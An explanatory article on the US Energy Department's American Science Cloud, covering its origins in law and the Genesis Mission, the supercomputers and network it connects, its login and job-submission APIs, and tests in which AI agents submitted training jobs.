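# The American Science Cloud and the Energy Department datasets behind the Genesis Mission

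## What the American Science Cloud is

The American Science Cloud (AmSC) is a shared layer of software and services that the US Department of Energy (DOE) is building over the supercomputers, scientific instruments and data archives of its national laboratories. It is meant to let researchers, and AI programs working for them, log in once and then find data, run computing jobs and use AI models at many sites. The machines and data stay where they are, and each laboratory still runs its own. AmSC is also the open-science part of the computing platform behind the Genesis Mission, a programme that President Donald Trump ordered in November 2025 to speed up research with AI. The mission aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

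In spring 2026 AmSC was still a fairly modest set of tools. *Intro to AmSC for HEP* (Childers, 2026), a talk for particle physicists, listed a login service, a central register of datasets, file transfer, commands for submitting jobs to three DOE supercomputing centres, a gateway to commercial and open AI models, and software for managing machine-learning work.

### The laboratories and their separate logins

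DOE has 17 national laboratories. Ten belong to its Office of Science, the largest federal sponsor of basic research in the physical sciences. The other seven report to the offices responsible for nuclear weapons, applied energy research and the cleanup of old nuclear sites. The Office of Science also pays for 28 user facilities, which are instruments and computing centres that outside researchers can apply to use. They include X-ray sources, particle accelerators, a genome institute and the supercomputing centres at Argonne, Berkeley and Oak Ridge.

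The Energy Sciences Network (ESnet) already connects these places at high speed. But Inder Monga, who runs ESnet, told Berkeley Lab in July 2026 that the laboratories and facilities still require "dozens of different login systems and interfaces". A scientist working across three sites may need three accounts and three ways of starting a job.

Such work is common. Dylan McReynolds, who leads data platforms at the Advanced Light Source, an X-ray facility in Berkeley, told Cindy Lee about a user from the Department of Agriculture who scans samples in California, processes the scans on a computer at Argonne in Illinois, and then makes the results available to agricultural researchers elsewhere. McReynolds conceded that his group could do all of this before AmSC. AmSC gives the group a common set of tools, which makes models and workflows easier to share with other facilities and the whole system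 easier to maintain.

For software the separate interfaces are a greater obstacle than for people, because a program written for one site's commands will usually fail at the next. In slides for a webinar in November 2025, the American Science Cloud (2025) team named three main problems to solve:

- making accounts and logins simpler through common procedures;
- giving users and AI agents (AI models that carry out a task in several steps by calling tools) one application programming interface, or API, which is a fixed set of commands by which one program uses another;
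- supporting scientific work that mixes simulation with the training of AI models and with inference, the running of a trained model to get an answer.

### From the budget law to the Genesis Mission

DOE was already working to join up the facilities before AmSC had its name. It was developing common interfaces and policies under a programme called Integrated Research Infrastructure, which AmSC builds on. Congress supplied the name and money in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act (Public Law 119-21), a budget law that took effect on 4 July 2025. Section 50404 defines an "American science cloud" as "a system of United States government, academic, and private sector programs and infrastructures". The system must use cloud computing technologies to support research, data sharing and computational analysis, and must comply with legal, regulatory and privacy standards.

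The rest of the section is mostly about data and models. The energy secretary must get the laboratories to work with US industry on cleaning and structuring DOE's scientific data for use by AI models. The secretary must also start "seed efforts" towards self-improving AI models for science and engineering, and DOE must provide those models to the scientific community through the American science cloud. Congress appropriated $150 million for all of this. It defined the cloud and required DOE to distribute the models through it, but did not explicitly order DOE to build one, which left the design almost entirely to the department.

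DOE added detail to that design on 22 August 2025 in a call for proposals, *The American Science Cloud (AmSC)* (2025). Congress had referred to government, academic and private programmes, but only DOE's own laboratories could apply, and they had until 15 September. The call had a planning figure of $40 million. It covered the infrastructure and excluded the training of large models, which went to a companion project, the Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon). AmSC started on 1 October 2025 for an initial twelve months.

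The project was thus nearly eight weeks old when the president signed Executive Order 14363 on 24 November, which the Federal Register published as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). The order directs the energy secretary to establish and operate an "American Science and Security Platform", and it lists what the platform must provide as far as is practicable:

- supercomputers and secure cloud computing able to train large models, run simulations and perform inference;
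- AI frameworks, including agents that explore designs, evaluate experiments and automate workflows;
- tools for prediction, simulation and design;
- foundation models, meaning large models that others can adapt to many tasks, for a range of scientific fields;
- secure access to datasets, whether open, proprietary, federally curated or synthetic;
- tools for experiments and manufacturing that AI directs or assists.

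The platform must also meet the rules on classified information, supply chains and cybersecurity, and DOE must vet its users. The order sets deadlines but provides no funding, and it mentions neither AmSC nor ModCon.

In *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025), a press release on new awards issued on 10 December, DOE called AmSC the "cornerstone" of the platform's infrastructure and ModCon the cornerstone of its work on models and data. DOE had already designed both projects to carry out the budget law, and in effect it now used them to begin the platform that the president had just ordered. AmSC therefore rests on both the law and the president's order. A later president could revoke the order and the law's definition would remain, but the law's money was available only until 30 September 2026.

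The order also called for a list of at least 20 scientific and technical challenges for the mission to work on. DOE published a list of 26 in February 2026, with topics ranging from electricity grids and fusion power to nuclear weapons. In July the White House opened the mission to more than 15 federal agencies, and the list grew to 33 challenges, as GovCIO Media reported in *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026).

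### The names and how they relate

Official pages and news reports use several overlapping names, and some of them treat the whole and its parts as the same thing.

| Name | What it is | Who leads or pays |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | The whole programme: platform, research awards, partnerships and challenges | The White House science office coordinates agencies; DOE carries out its own part |
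| American Science and Security Platform | The computing, data, models and experimental tools that the order requires, for open and classified work | The Office of Science and NNSA each fund teams |
| American Science Cloud (AmSC) | Shared infrastructure and services for open science | Office of Science |
| Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon) | Laboratory teams that build AI models and prepare data | Office of Science |

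In slides prepared for research applicants in March 2026, the Department of Energy (DOE) says that its Office of Science funds AmSC and ModCon, while the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) funds separate teams. NNSA is the part of DOE that maintains US nuclear weapons. The two sides collaborate on the platform, and NNSA also has its own mechanism for national security challenges.

ModCon gives research teams methods and tools, such as software for preparing data, standard forms for describing datasets, and ways to evaluate models. AmSC provides the login, storage, computers and inference service that teams need to use these tools and methods. The Department of Energy's *Transformational AI and Data*, ModCon's web page, describes a single path onto AmSC for both, with ModCon's research tools moving there as supported services.

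The distinction between AmSC and the wider platform matters more, because it largely separates open work from secret work. Monga described AmSC as the infrastructure layer "for open science" within the Genesis platform. For the platform as a whole, the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team* pledged in an April 2026 fact sheet to serve "open, restricted, and classified environments". A statement that "the platform" will use classified weapons data is therefore not evidence that such data will be in AmSC.

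The separation is not complete, however. In its call, DOE required AmSC's test system to include a secure enclave, a walled-off area for data and jobs that need stronger protection. DOE also asked for an API that could at least be extended to national security work. AmSC's leaders planned to coordinate with NNSA's AI Innovation Platform on architecture and security, and gave NNSA a place on their advisory council.

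Some laboratory pages, such as Lee's article for the Advanced Light Source, use the name "American Science and Security Cloud", which appears in neither the budget law nor the executive order. The article's description of this "cloud" closely follows DOE's wording for the American Science and Security Platform, but the services McReynolds then discusses, which Oak Ridge coordinates, are those of AmSC. The name is best read as a blend of the two. GovCIO Media made a related error in describing the "launch" of AmSC as part of the mission's expansion in summer 2026, when the project was already about nine months old.

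### Federated, and not a commercial cloud

AmSC is federated, meaning that its sites follow common rules and interfaces while each keeps and runs its own machines and data. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The American Science Cloud for Transformational AI and Accelerated Discovery*, the project's official description, says that AmSC "federates rather than centralizes". It does so because a large instrument or simulation can produce too much data to copy easily to a distant data centre, and AmSC's designers want AI jobs to be able to run near the source.

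The American Science Cloud team's slides describe a simple case. A group at an experimental facility moves a dataset to one of AmSC's computing sites and registers it in a shared catalog of metadata, which is structured information about a dataset's origin, format, location and access rules. The group then adds an AI model to a second catalog, trains the model on the new data and reports the results to the scientists. People would at first do this by hand through a web portal, and programs would later do all of it through the API.

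The American Science Cloud depends on AI-ready data, meaning data cleaned, checked and described well enough for a model to learn from. Congress and DOE paired the infrastructure with a large effort to improve the data itself because a common login does not fix badly labelled files.

Although AmSC's machines and archives are spread across the country, some parts of the system are central. In the November 2025 design, each scientific service, such as the data catalog or inference, exists only once and has a single point of entry, from which it can pass work to several facilities. This makes the system simple for users, but it also means that a fault in a shared service could affect people at every site.

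DOE's call used "cloud-like" for a system that hides the complexity of the underlying equipment from the user, so that pieces of it are easy to combine. This is narrower than the usual meaning of "cloud", which is computing that customers rent from companies such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The call also told applicants not to include large supercomputers in their plans, since DOE's existing centres would provide the computing. Researchers at those centres are granted a set amount of computing time or model use, called an allocation, and AmSC has to meter what they consume.

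The team's list of industry collaborators in November 2025 included Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and AMD. By July 2026, according to Monga, AmSC's common layer also provided access to commercial cloud services and leading AI models. Oak Ridge describes these as additions to a backbone that stays "vendor-neutral", or independent of any one supplier. DOE and its laboratories control AmSC even when a job runs on a company's machines, so it is not a commercial cloud.

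### Who leads it

Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee leads the project. Georgia Tourassi, who heads the laboratory's computing directorate, is the project director, and ESnet's *Q&A* (2026) names Monga, of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, as project deputy. The team's first organisation chart also listed a second deputy, Arjun Shankar, and a chief technology officer, Sarp Oral, both at Oak Ridge. Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science, directs the wider Genesis Mission for the department, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, provides general leadership for it across the government.

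Most of the equipment and much of the staff belong to infrastructure partners, the laboratory groups and facilities that contribute computers, data or services. DOE distinguishes them from data providers, who create or curate data and use AmSC but do not help develop it. The department's March 2026 slides list 17 partners, one more than the team showed in November. The added partner is a project at General Atomics, which runs the DIII-D fusion experiment in San Diego.

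A later DOE presentation for the AI+ Expo lists 12 participating laboratories, including nine of the ten Office of Science laboratories. The other three work on applied energy. None of NNSA's three weapons laboratories is included, which is consistent with the division of funding.

Tourassi's team has to coordinate groups that mostly work for other laboratories, and it also depends on decisions by federal staff at headquarters in Washington. DOE's call left those staff to set policy on cybersecurity, shared identity and user agreements, including the agreements that settle rights in data and AI models, so the engineers can build a common login but cannot decide on their own who can use it.

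## The supercomputers, network and commercial clouds it connects

AmSC has no supercomputer of its own. Its November 2025 design relied on three machines that DOE's Office of Science already ran for open research: Frontier at Oak Ridge, Aurora at Argonne and Perlmutter at Berkeley Lab. Lux, a smaller machine aimed at AI, opened at Oak Ridge a year later. DOE has four more on the way. *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!*, a DOE slide deck from early 2026, presents the machines the department is acquiring jointly with companies as extra capacity for AmSC.

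All eight get most of their speed from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out thousands of calculations at once. A petaflop is 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations per second, and an exaflop is 1,000 petaflops. The speeds in the table are scores on High Performance Linpack, a test in which the computer solves a very large set of linear equations using 64-bit numbers.

| State in late 2026 | Machine and site | Main partners | GPUs | Measured 64-bit speed (petaflops) | Dates |
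|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | Frontier, Oak Ridge | HPE, AMD | AMD MI250X | 1,353 | Since 2022 |
| Running | Aurora, Argonne | Intel, HPE | Intel Data Center GPU Max | 1,012 | Open to researchers since 2025 |
| Running | Perlmutter, Berkeley | HPE, Nvidia | Nvidia A100 | About 79 | Since 2021 |
| Running | Lux, Oak Ridge | AMD, HPE | More than 4,000 AMD MI355X | 221 | Due early 2026, then July; live in November |
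| Planned | Equinox, Argonne | Nvidia, Oracle | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | None yet | Due in the first half of 2026; late |
| Planned | Solstice, Argonne | Nvidia, Oracle | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | None yet | Second phase, after Equinox |
| Planned | Doudna, Berkeley | Dell, Nvidia | Nvidia Vera Rubin | None yet | Originally due in late 2026 |
| Planned | Discovery, Oak Ridge | HPE, AMD | AMD MI430X | None yet | Delivery in 2028 |

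### The running machines

In 2022, Frontier became the first computer to pass one exaflop in 64-bit arithmetic. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), the June edition of a twice-yearly ranking, still placed it third in the world, behind a Chinese machine and El Capitan, a weapons laboratory computer outside AmSC. The top ten had not changed by November, according to TOP500's news page *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). Frontier draws 24.6 megawatts and is used mainly for simulations on a scale that few other computers can run.

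Aurora, in fourth place, draws 38.7 megawatts, more than one and a half times as much as Frontier, but has only three-quarters of its Linpack speed. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF) runs Aurora for projects that combine simulation, AI and data analysis. The facility also runs language models for researchers. According to ALCF's *Genesis Mission*, the facility's AI Testbed, a collection of experimental AI machines, handles inference for AmSC.

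Perlmutter is older and much smaller. It belongs to the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC), which serves researchers across the Office of Science's programmes, including many whose jobs do not need a machine the size of Frontier. Its Linpack score dates from 2023.

Lux arrived later than its sponsors had said it would. DOE (2025) announced it on 27 October 2025 for "early 2026". In May 2026, Tourassi said it would be operational by July, according to GovCIO Media's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model* (2026). By July, AMD expected the first funded projects to start in October, and StorageReview's *AMD's Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer* described the machine as still under construction. Lux entered the Top500 in 14th place on 16 November, and four days later *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) reported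 that it was live, about four months after the July date. It still went from announcement to operation in little more than a year, while Discovery, which DOE announced on the same day as Lux, is not due until 2028.

The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) operates Lux alongside Frontier. Lux has more than 500 nodes, each a separate computer with eight GPUs, and each GPU has 288 gigabytes of fast memory. According to OLCF, users can run their work through either of two scheduling systems, Slurm or Kubernetes. Slurm, the usual choice at supercomputing centres, holds a job in a queue until enough nodes are free and then runs it to the end. Kubernetes, which comes from commercial cloud computing, keeps services running continuously, so it suits an AI model that must answer requests at any hour. OLCF will adjust how many nodes each system gets as demand changes.

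Lux has the same security controls as Frontier, which allow export-controlled software and data. The OLCF plans stronger controls that would also allow protected health information and data covered by the US International Traffic in Arms Regulations.

Several laboratories contribute smaller computing systems to AmSC, including SLAC's shared data facility in California, the scientific computing centre at Brookhaven in New York and the Stellar-AI system at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. DOE is also planning a High Performance Data Facility, led by Jefferson Lab in Virginia with Berkeley Lab. The facility's team is focusing the design and an early system on AmSC's data services.

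### Why the published speeds are hard to compare

Companies often advertise AI computers with figures far above anything in the table because they count operations on less precise numbers. A 64-bit number carries about 16 significant decimal digits, while an 8-bit number can take only 256 values and a 4-bit number only 16.

Many simulations need the extra digits. A model of a fusion plasma, for example, calculates each moment from the one before, so small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. Neural networks tolerate less precise numbers much better because their behaviour depends on the combined effect of many approximate values. Shorter numbers also need less circuitry and memory, so a chip can process far more of them per second.

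Lux shows how large the gap is. The OLCF gives these peak speeds, meaning what the chips could do if every arithmetic unit were busy all the time:

- 317 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, for simulation;
- 20,000 petaflops in 8-bit arithmetic, for training AI models;
- 40,000 petaflops in 4-bit arithmetic, for inference.

The last of these is a theoretical peak for lower-precision arithmetic, so it isn't comparable with Frontier's score of 1,353 petaflops, which was measured on the 64-bit Linpack test. Frontier is about six times as fast as Lux on that test, although the mismatched figures would suggest that Lux is about 30 times as fast as Frontier. Lux achieved 221 petaflops on Linpack, or 70% of its 64-bit peak of 317, while Aurora achieved only 51% of its peak.

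TOP500 publishes a second test, HPL-MxP, which allows a mixture of precisions. The computer finds a rough solution to the equations with low-precision numbers, then uses higher-precision ones to measure and correct the error, repeating the correction until the answer is as accurate as a 64-bit calculation. Aurora scores 11.6 exaflops on this test and Frontier 11.4, although Frontier ranks above Aurora on Linpack. HPL-MxP is a fairer guide to hardware for AI than Linpack, but it still measures how fast a computer solves equations, so the score does not show how quickly it would train a particular model.

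A third test, High-Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG), gives much lower numbers because the computer spends most of its time fetching data from memory, as it does in many real simulations. Frontier scores 14 petaflops on HPCG, about 1% of its Linpack score, and Aurora scores 5.6 petaflops. Raising peak arithmetic speed may help such work little unless the memory also becomes faster.

Nvidia and its partners have advertised 2,200 exaflops for Equinox and Solstice together, the largest figure of all, though neither machine exists yet. HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* identified this as "AI performance", a different measure from the one in the TOP500 ranking. It works out to 20 petaflops for each of the 110,000 GPUs. Lux's GPUs reach about 10 petaflops each in 4-bit arithmetic and less than 0.1 in 64-bit. The 2,200 exaflops should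 therefore be compared with Lux's 40 exaflops for inference, and even then only loosely, because chipmakers count low-precision operations in different ways.

### The planned machines

In October 2025 DOE said that construction of Equinox would begin immediately, and *DOE teams with Oracle, Nvidia to build its largest AI supercomputer* (Marshall, 2025) gave the first half of 2026 as the delivery date. In July 2026 the ALCF's website still described both Equinox and Solstice as "in early stages of development". Lux was the first Genesis machine to go live, so Equinox was at least several months behind schedule by late November.

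Solstice is much larger, with 100,000 GPUs planned, and would be the largest AI supercomputer in DOE's laboratories, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't* lists its power as 200 megawatts, about three times what Frontier and Aurora draw together. A project of that size depends as much on electricity supply and construction as on chips, and a machine one-tenth as large has been delayed, so Solstice's opening date is uncertain. Argonne has also announced three other Nvidia systems, named Tara, Minerva and Janus.

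Discovery is the long-term successor to Frontier. HPE will build it with AMD's "Venice" processors and MI430X GPUs. TechInformed's *US Department of Energy and AMD to deploy two AI supercomputers* describes the design as "Bandwidth Everywhere". Bandwidth here means the rate at which data can move within the machine, and slow data movement is the weakness that the HPCG test exposes. Discovery is supposed to serve both simulation and AI.

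Doudna will succeed Perlmutter. DOE announced it in May 2025 as a Dell machine with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, due in late 2026. The department's timeline includes a smaller early-access system, Cech, where researchers can adapt their software first. The timeline also shows a sixth year of operation for Frontier and an extension for Perlmutter, so users would still have machines to work on if the replacements are late.

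### Who owns the new machines and who gets the time

DOE has traditionally bought its supercomputers. It set the requirements and chose a supplier through a long procurement, and researchers competed for time on the machine. But Energy Secretary Chris Wright said at an exhibition in May 2026 that "the government is not going to design the new biggest machines" and that DOE would instead make business deals with companies already building such systems for themselves.

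The terms are clearest for Lux, in which AMD and DOE are both investing. Oak Ridge National Laboratory is leasing the system, not buying it, Tourassi told GovCIO Media, so it remains privately owned, presumably by AMD. Oak Ridge operates the machine and provides the building, electricity and cooling. TechInformed puts the combined value of the Lux and Discovery deals at more than $1 billion but doesn't give a separate figure for each.

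In return for its investment, AMD gets access to a large working installation of its own chips. Lux offers 3.5 million node-hours a year (a node-hour is one node used for one hour). The OLCF dedicates half of them to the Genesis Mission and reserves the other half for paying users, public or private. AMD will use some of the paid half for development and testing and offer some to partners it chooses. The Genesis share is equivalent to running about 1,600 of the machine's 4,000 or more GPUs all year.

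DOE charges paying users its rate for proprietary work at its user facilities, which it generally sets to recover its full costs. They must commit to at least 175,000 node-hours over six months. That is a tenth of the paid half's node-hours for a year, enough to keep about 40 nodes busy for the six months or 400 nodes for 18 days. One prospective user, Arena Physica, plans to train a model of electromagnetic fields on Lux with AMD. According to EconoTimes' *Arena Physica Plans Heaviside Training on AMD-Powered Lux* (2026), the company has not disclosed how much time it will get.

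Oracle's part in Lux is less clear. OLCF's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers* (2025) described plans for Lux to use Oracle's cloud infrastructure, but the facility's description of the finished machine names only AMD as DOE's co-investor and does not mention Oracle.

Much less is public about the Argonne deals. DOE and the ALCF describe Equinox and Solstice as partnerships with Nvidia and Oracle. Verdict reports that both machines will be on Argonne's campus and that industry will take part in Solstice and contribute uses for it. DOE and the ALCF did not say in their announcements who will own the machines, who will pay for the electricity or what share of the time the companies will receive. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who keeps public notes on such systems, found it unclear who was paying for Solstice and what research it was for. The missing terms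 matter more at Argonne than at Oak Ridge because, if the companies took half of Solstice, their share would amount to more than ten times as many GPUs as Lux has.

### The network between the sites

ESnet links the laboratories and also carries data to universities and research institutions around the world. It is a DOE user facility run from Berkeley Lab. When ESnet completed its current generation of equipment in 2022, it reported a total capacity of 46 terabits per second across all its links, with individual backbone links of 400 gigabits to 1 terabit per second. No single transfer can use the total capacity, because the slowest part of its route limits its speed.

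American Science Cloud (AmSC) engineers planned a virtual private network over ESnet, according to the team's slides. Traffic between participating sites would travel over the same fibres as other ESnet traffic, but the routers would keep it separate.

A simple calculation gives the best possible time for a large transfer. One petabyte is 10<sup>15</sup> bytes, or 8 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits. At 400 gigabits per second:

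8 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits ÷ (4 × 10<sup>11</sup> bits per second) = 20,000 seconds, or about 5.6 hours.

The same transfer takes 22 hours at 100 gigabits per second and more than nine days at 10 gigabits per second, a common speed for a single laboratory computer.

Real transfers seldom reach the full rate, often because of the equipment at either end. To fill a 400-gigabit link, the storage systems must read and write 50 gigabytes per second while serving other users. If the slower of the two runs at only 5 gigabytes per second, the petabyte takes 2.3 days, even on a faster network. Small files slow the transfer further, because the computers must open, record and close each one. If a petabyte were divided into a billion one-megabyte files, handled one at a time, an extra millisecond per file would add 11 or 12 days. Checking the copy against the original and sharing the link with other traffic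 also add time.

Distance causes a subtler problem. Most transfers use the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), in which the receiving computer confirms what has arrived. A signal takes very roughly 50 milliseconds to travel from California to the laboratories in Illinois or Tennessee and back. To keep a 400-gigabit link full, the sender must therefore have 2.5 gigabytes in transit at any moment. Classic versions of TCP treat a lost packet (a small block of data) as a sign of congestion and cut their speed sharply. For these versions, engineers estimate the highest rate of a single stream as

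rate ≈ 1.22 × *S* ÷ (*T* × √*p*),

where *S* is the packet size, *T* the time for the round trip and *p* the fraction of packets lost. With packets of 9,000 bytes, a round trip of 50 milliseconds and the loss of one packet in a million, the result is about 1.8 gigabits per second, less than half of 1% of the link's capacity. Newer versions of TCP recover better. Transfer software also gets around the limit by opening many streams at once, and network engineers go to great lengths to prevent even tiny losses.

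Moving the data is worthwhile only if the distant computer saves more time than the copy takes. Suppose a job on one petabyte would take ten days at the instrument's own computing centre and one day on Aurora. Copying the data would save time even at a tenth of the full rate, when the copy takes 2.3 days. If the job would take six hours locally and one hour on Aurora, copying would make it slower even at the full rate.

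A program that reads the data once and keeps only a small part should run where the data are. If it reduces a petabyte to 10 terabytes, the result can cross a 400-gigabit-per-second link in 200 seconds. An experiment that needs an answer while the sample is still in the beam cannot wait for a long transfer. But training a large model may require thousands of GPUs that the instrument's laboratory does not have, and it often reads the same data several times. In that case, the data can be copied once to a supercomputing centre and used there throughout the project.

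Frontier and Lux share Orion, a storage system at Oak Ridge with a capacity of more than 600 petabytes. A team with time on both machines can therefore run a simulation on Frontier and train a model on the output with Lux, without a long-distance transfer.

### What the companies supply

Besides cloud providers and chipmakers, the project's November 2025 list of industry collaborators included the computer makers Dell and HPE and the network equipment makers Cisco and Nokia. Listed companies do not necessarily have contracts to supply AmSC. Researchers use technology from several of them mainly through the supercomputers described above. HPE built Frontier and Perlmutter and worked with Intel on Aurora, and the three machines use GPUs from AMD, Nvidia and Intel, respectively.

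The commercial clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google are useful to AmSC when a project needs a service at short notice or must keep one running for months, because supercomputers mostly run jobs that wait in a queue and then finish. These clouds are also one of the main ways to use leading commercial AI models, which developers generally do not let customers copy onto their own computers.

Each cloud provider has its own commands for starting a machine or storing a file. AmSC planned to put a common interface over them, consistent with the one for DOE's own facilities, so that a researcher's program would need fewer changes to run in either place. Some infrastructure partners were to run a single piece of work across laboratory and commercial machines and check that it ran securely. The team's nine-month goal, which would have fallen in mid-2026, was an AI agent that found data, trained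 a model and used it across DOE and cloud resources without a person directing each step.

To use a commercial cloud to process a petabyte stored at Argonne, researchers must still move the data to the company's data centre, and providers commonly charge customers to take large amounts of data out. Commercial clouds are therefore best suited to jobs with modest amounts of data or with data already stored there.

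The Genesis Mission's dealings with industry go well beyond AmSC. By May 2026, DOE had agreements with 24 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI. These agreements set terms for working together but do not in themselves connect a company's computers to AmSC or give researchers time on them.

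## How a user or an AI agent logs in, runs jobs and calls models

To run a job through AmSC, a researcher needs an account, project membership and an access token, which is a string of characters that a program sends with each request to prove who is making it. The request goes through AmSC's API to the site that will run the job, and the site puts the job in its own queue. Calls to language models take a shorter route through a separate service, the Model Access Gateway. By spring 2026, researchers and AI agents had successfully used most parts of both routes. But the supercomputing centres still required their own accounts, so the single login did not yet give access to every machine.

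### Accounts, identities and projects

The researcher starts at myAmSC, a web portal, and picks their home laboratory from a list. The portal sends the browser to that laboratory's login page. The laboratory checks the password, which AmSC never handles, and AmSC receives a signed message confirming who the person is. This method is called federated identity, and AmSC uses PingIdentity software and OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "sign in with Google" buttons, to implement it.

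The portal accepts identities from Argonne, Berkeley Lab, Oak Ridge and SLAC, according to American Science Cloud's *Getting Started*. Staff at Los Alamos, Livermore, Sandia and Pacific Northwest use DOE's OneID login, which may work only from the laboratory's network. Everyone else, including university researchers and staff at laboratories such as Brookhaven and Fermilab, has to create an AmSC account with a new password. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) described a broader goal of a login that would let any partner institution, including a private business, use its own identity.

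Logging in confirms a user's identity but does not grant access to anything. A new user also fills in a form and waits for AmSC to review it. AmSC then ties the account to the identity used in the application, so a person with two logins, such as one from Argonne and one from its computing centre, should keep using the one they applied with.

AmSC grants computing time and model use to projects rather than individuals. The principal investigator, who leads the project, must already hold a Genesis Mission award before asking AmSC to create it. Each team member then asks to join, and the leader or a co-leader approves the request. After the approval email arrives, members should wait 15 minutes for the permission to reach all of AmSC's systems.

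In January 2026, the login system accepted only ESnet and OLCF accounts, the American Science Cloud (AmSC) team reported in a second webinar. By May, according to Childers, users logged in through Globus, a widely used service for research logins and file transfer, and AmSC also checked them against a list of permitted people. Tourassi told FedScoop in July that single sign-on had been an administrative challenge as well as a technical one. Each laboratory is responsible for the security of its own machines, so it must agree to trust another laboratory's identity checks.

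### From the AmSC API to a site's queue

In the November 2025 design, programs send every call to the AmSC API, which passes it to the right service, such as the data catalog or inference. By January 2026, the team had a Python library that could list datasets and register new ones from a notebook, an interactive document that mixes code and results.

The design includes a "facility coordinator" for computing jobs. Users can name a site in their request, and if they don't, the coordinator picks the most suitable one, according to American Science Cloud's *Webinar Q&A*. The coordinator cannot split one job between sites, and it can send work only to resources that the user's account has permission to use.

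The coordinator sends the job to the chosen site through the Integrated Research Infrastructure (IRI) API, which each centre installs in front of its own systems. These systems use different commands. Argonne schedules jobs with PBS, for example, while Oak Ridge uses Slurm. With the IRI API, a program can send requests in a common form, and software at the site translates them.

The American Science Cloud's *IRI-API* lists functions for checking a machine's status, managing jobs and files, looking up allocations, and controlling wider resources and network connections. In May 2026, its file functions were still limited.

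Argonne's version shows what a site needs to know. According to ALCF, a request to run a job must carry a valid token and give:

- the program to run and its arguments;
- the number of nodes and the maximum running time;
- the queue, which determines the rules for the job;
- the project whose allocation will pay;
- the file systems that the job will need.

The API accepts jobs for Aurora and two smaller machines, Polaris and Crux. It reports each job as new, queued, held, active, completed, failed or canceled. For file commands, the API returns a task number at once, and the program must ask later for the result. Argonne temporarily limits these commands to users of Aurora and Sophia, a smaller GPU system.

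Oak Ridge also sets separate permissions for different tasks. OLCF's *API Reference* describes one scope, or set of permitted operations, for submitting computing jobs and another for streaming data, so someone who steals a token that covers only data streaming cannot use it to submit jobs. The reference also describes a command that cancels a token.

### A worked example: data in Berkeley, training at Argonne

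Suppose a materials scientist at SLAC wants to fine-tune an AI model, which means to continue training an existing model on specialised data. The data are at NERSC in Berkeley, and the training will run on Aurora at Argonne, where the scientist's project has an allocation.

| Step | Automatic or manual | What the system or site checks | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log in to AmSC | Automatic after AmSC approves the account | SLAC identity | The identity is not the one tied to the account |
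| Join the project | The project leader approves | Project membership | The permission has not yet reached every system |
| Get access to Argonne's API | Argonne approves an account; the scientist logs in through a browser | Argonne credentials | The scientist has only an AmSC account |
| Copy the data | Globus copies the files once a person or program starts the transfer | Permission to read in Berkeley and write at Argonne | Permission is missing, or the storage is full |
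| Submit the job | Automatic | Token, queue, project and requested resources | The request names the wrong project or file system |
| Wait and train | Argonne's scheduler starts the job | Free nodes and the job's priority | The program crashes or runs out of time |
| Save and register the model | The program saves the files; registration needs manual work | Permission to write and to add a catalog entry | The model stays at Argonne with no entry in the catalog |

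This procedure falls short of the promised single login mainly because Argonne's instructions for its API still require users to log in with a separate Argonne account. *ModCon and AmSC Interconnections* (Corley, 2026), a talk by ModCon's deputy director, called a single AmSC token "critical for scale" and listed it among the gaps to close before October. Staff were also adding users' Globus identities to the permitted list by hand, which would be slow for the more than 100 teams the organisers expected.

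The transfer needs manual work too. In January AmSC could move data between NERSC and Oak Ridge using tokens it issued itself. By May it had a wider data movement service built on Globus, but Corley still considered automated transfers between facilities unfinished. Aurora can't read the files directly from Berkeley's storage, so the training program will fail if it starts before the copy is complete.

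A long job can outlast an agent's login. A token for Argonne's API lasts 48 hours, and software can renew it for up to seven days before a person must log in again. If a job waits five days in the queue and then runs for three, it should still finish, because the scheduler already has it. But an agent using the same login could not check the job on the eighth day, or submit the next one, until the scientist logged in again.

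### Agents that submit their own jobs

An AI agent can follow the same procedure because each step after the approvals is a command that a program can send. AmSC and ModCon tested this at a meeting of more than 180 people on 7–9 April 2026, after two smaller meetings in January and February.

In one demonstration, a researcher typed "run MNIST training on Polaris" into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. MNIST is a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The agent wrote the training program and the job script, authenticated with Argonne and Globus, transferred the files, submitted the job through the IRI API, waited for it to finish and wrote a report. The whole process took under two minutes. The training ran for 14.3 seconds on one GPU, and the model identified 99.3% of the digits correctly.

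The test used the same services that Argonne's ordinary users have, so it is good evidence that the connection works. But the scientific task, MNIST, is a beginner's exercise, the job hardly had to wait, and only one computing centre took part, so the test covered none of the harder steps in the Berkeley example.

A second agent moved a training code called MATEY from Frontier to Polaris, whose GPUs come from a different maker. It built the software the code needed, got past six errors and completed a training run in 55 minutes. In a third test, a SLAC-led team took about two hours to set up an agent that submitted materials calculations to Perlmutter in response to plain-language requests.

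The tests also showed that agents could not reliably tell a stalled job from a running one, Corley reported. None of the seven states in Argonne's API is for a program that has frozen but still occupies its nodes, and a scheduler would normally list such a job as active. An agent might wait for hours while a frozen job uses up the project's allocation, or cancel a healthy job that seems slow. It helps if the program regularly writes its progress to a file that the agent can read.

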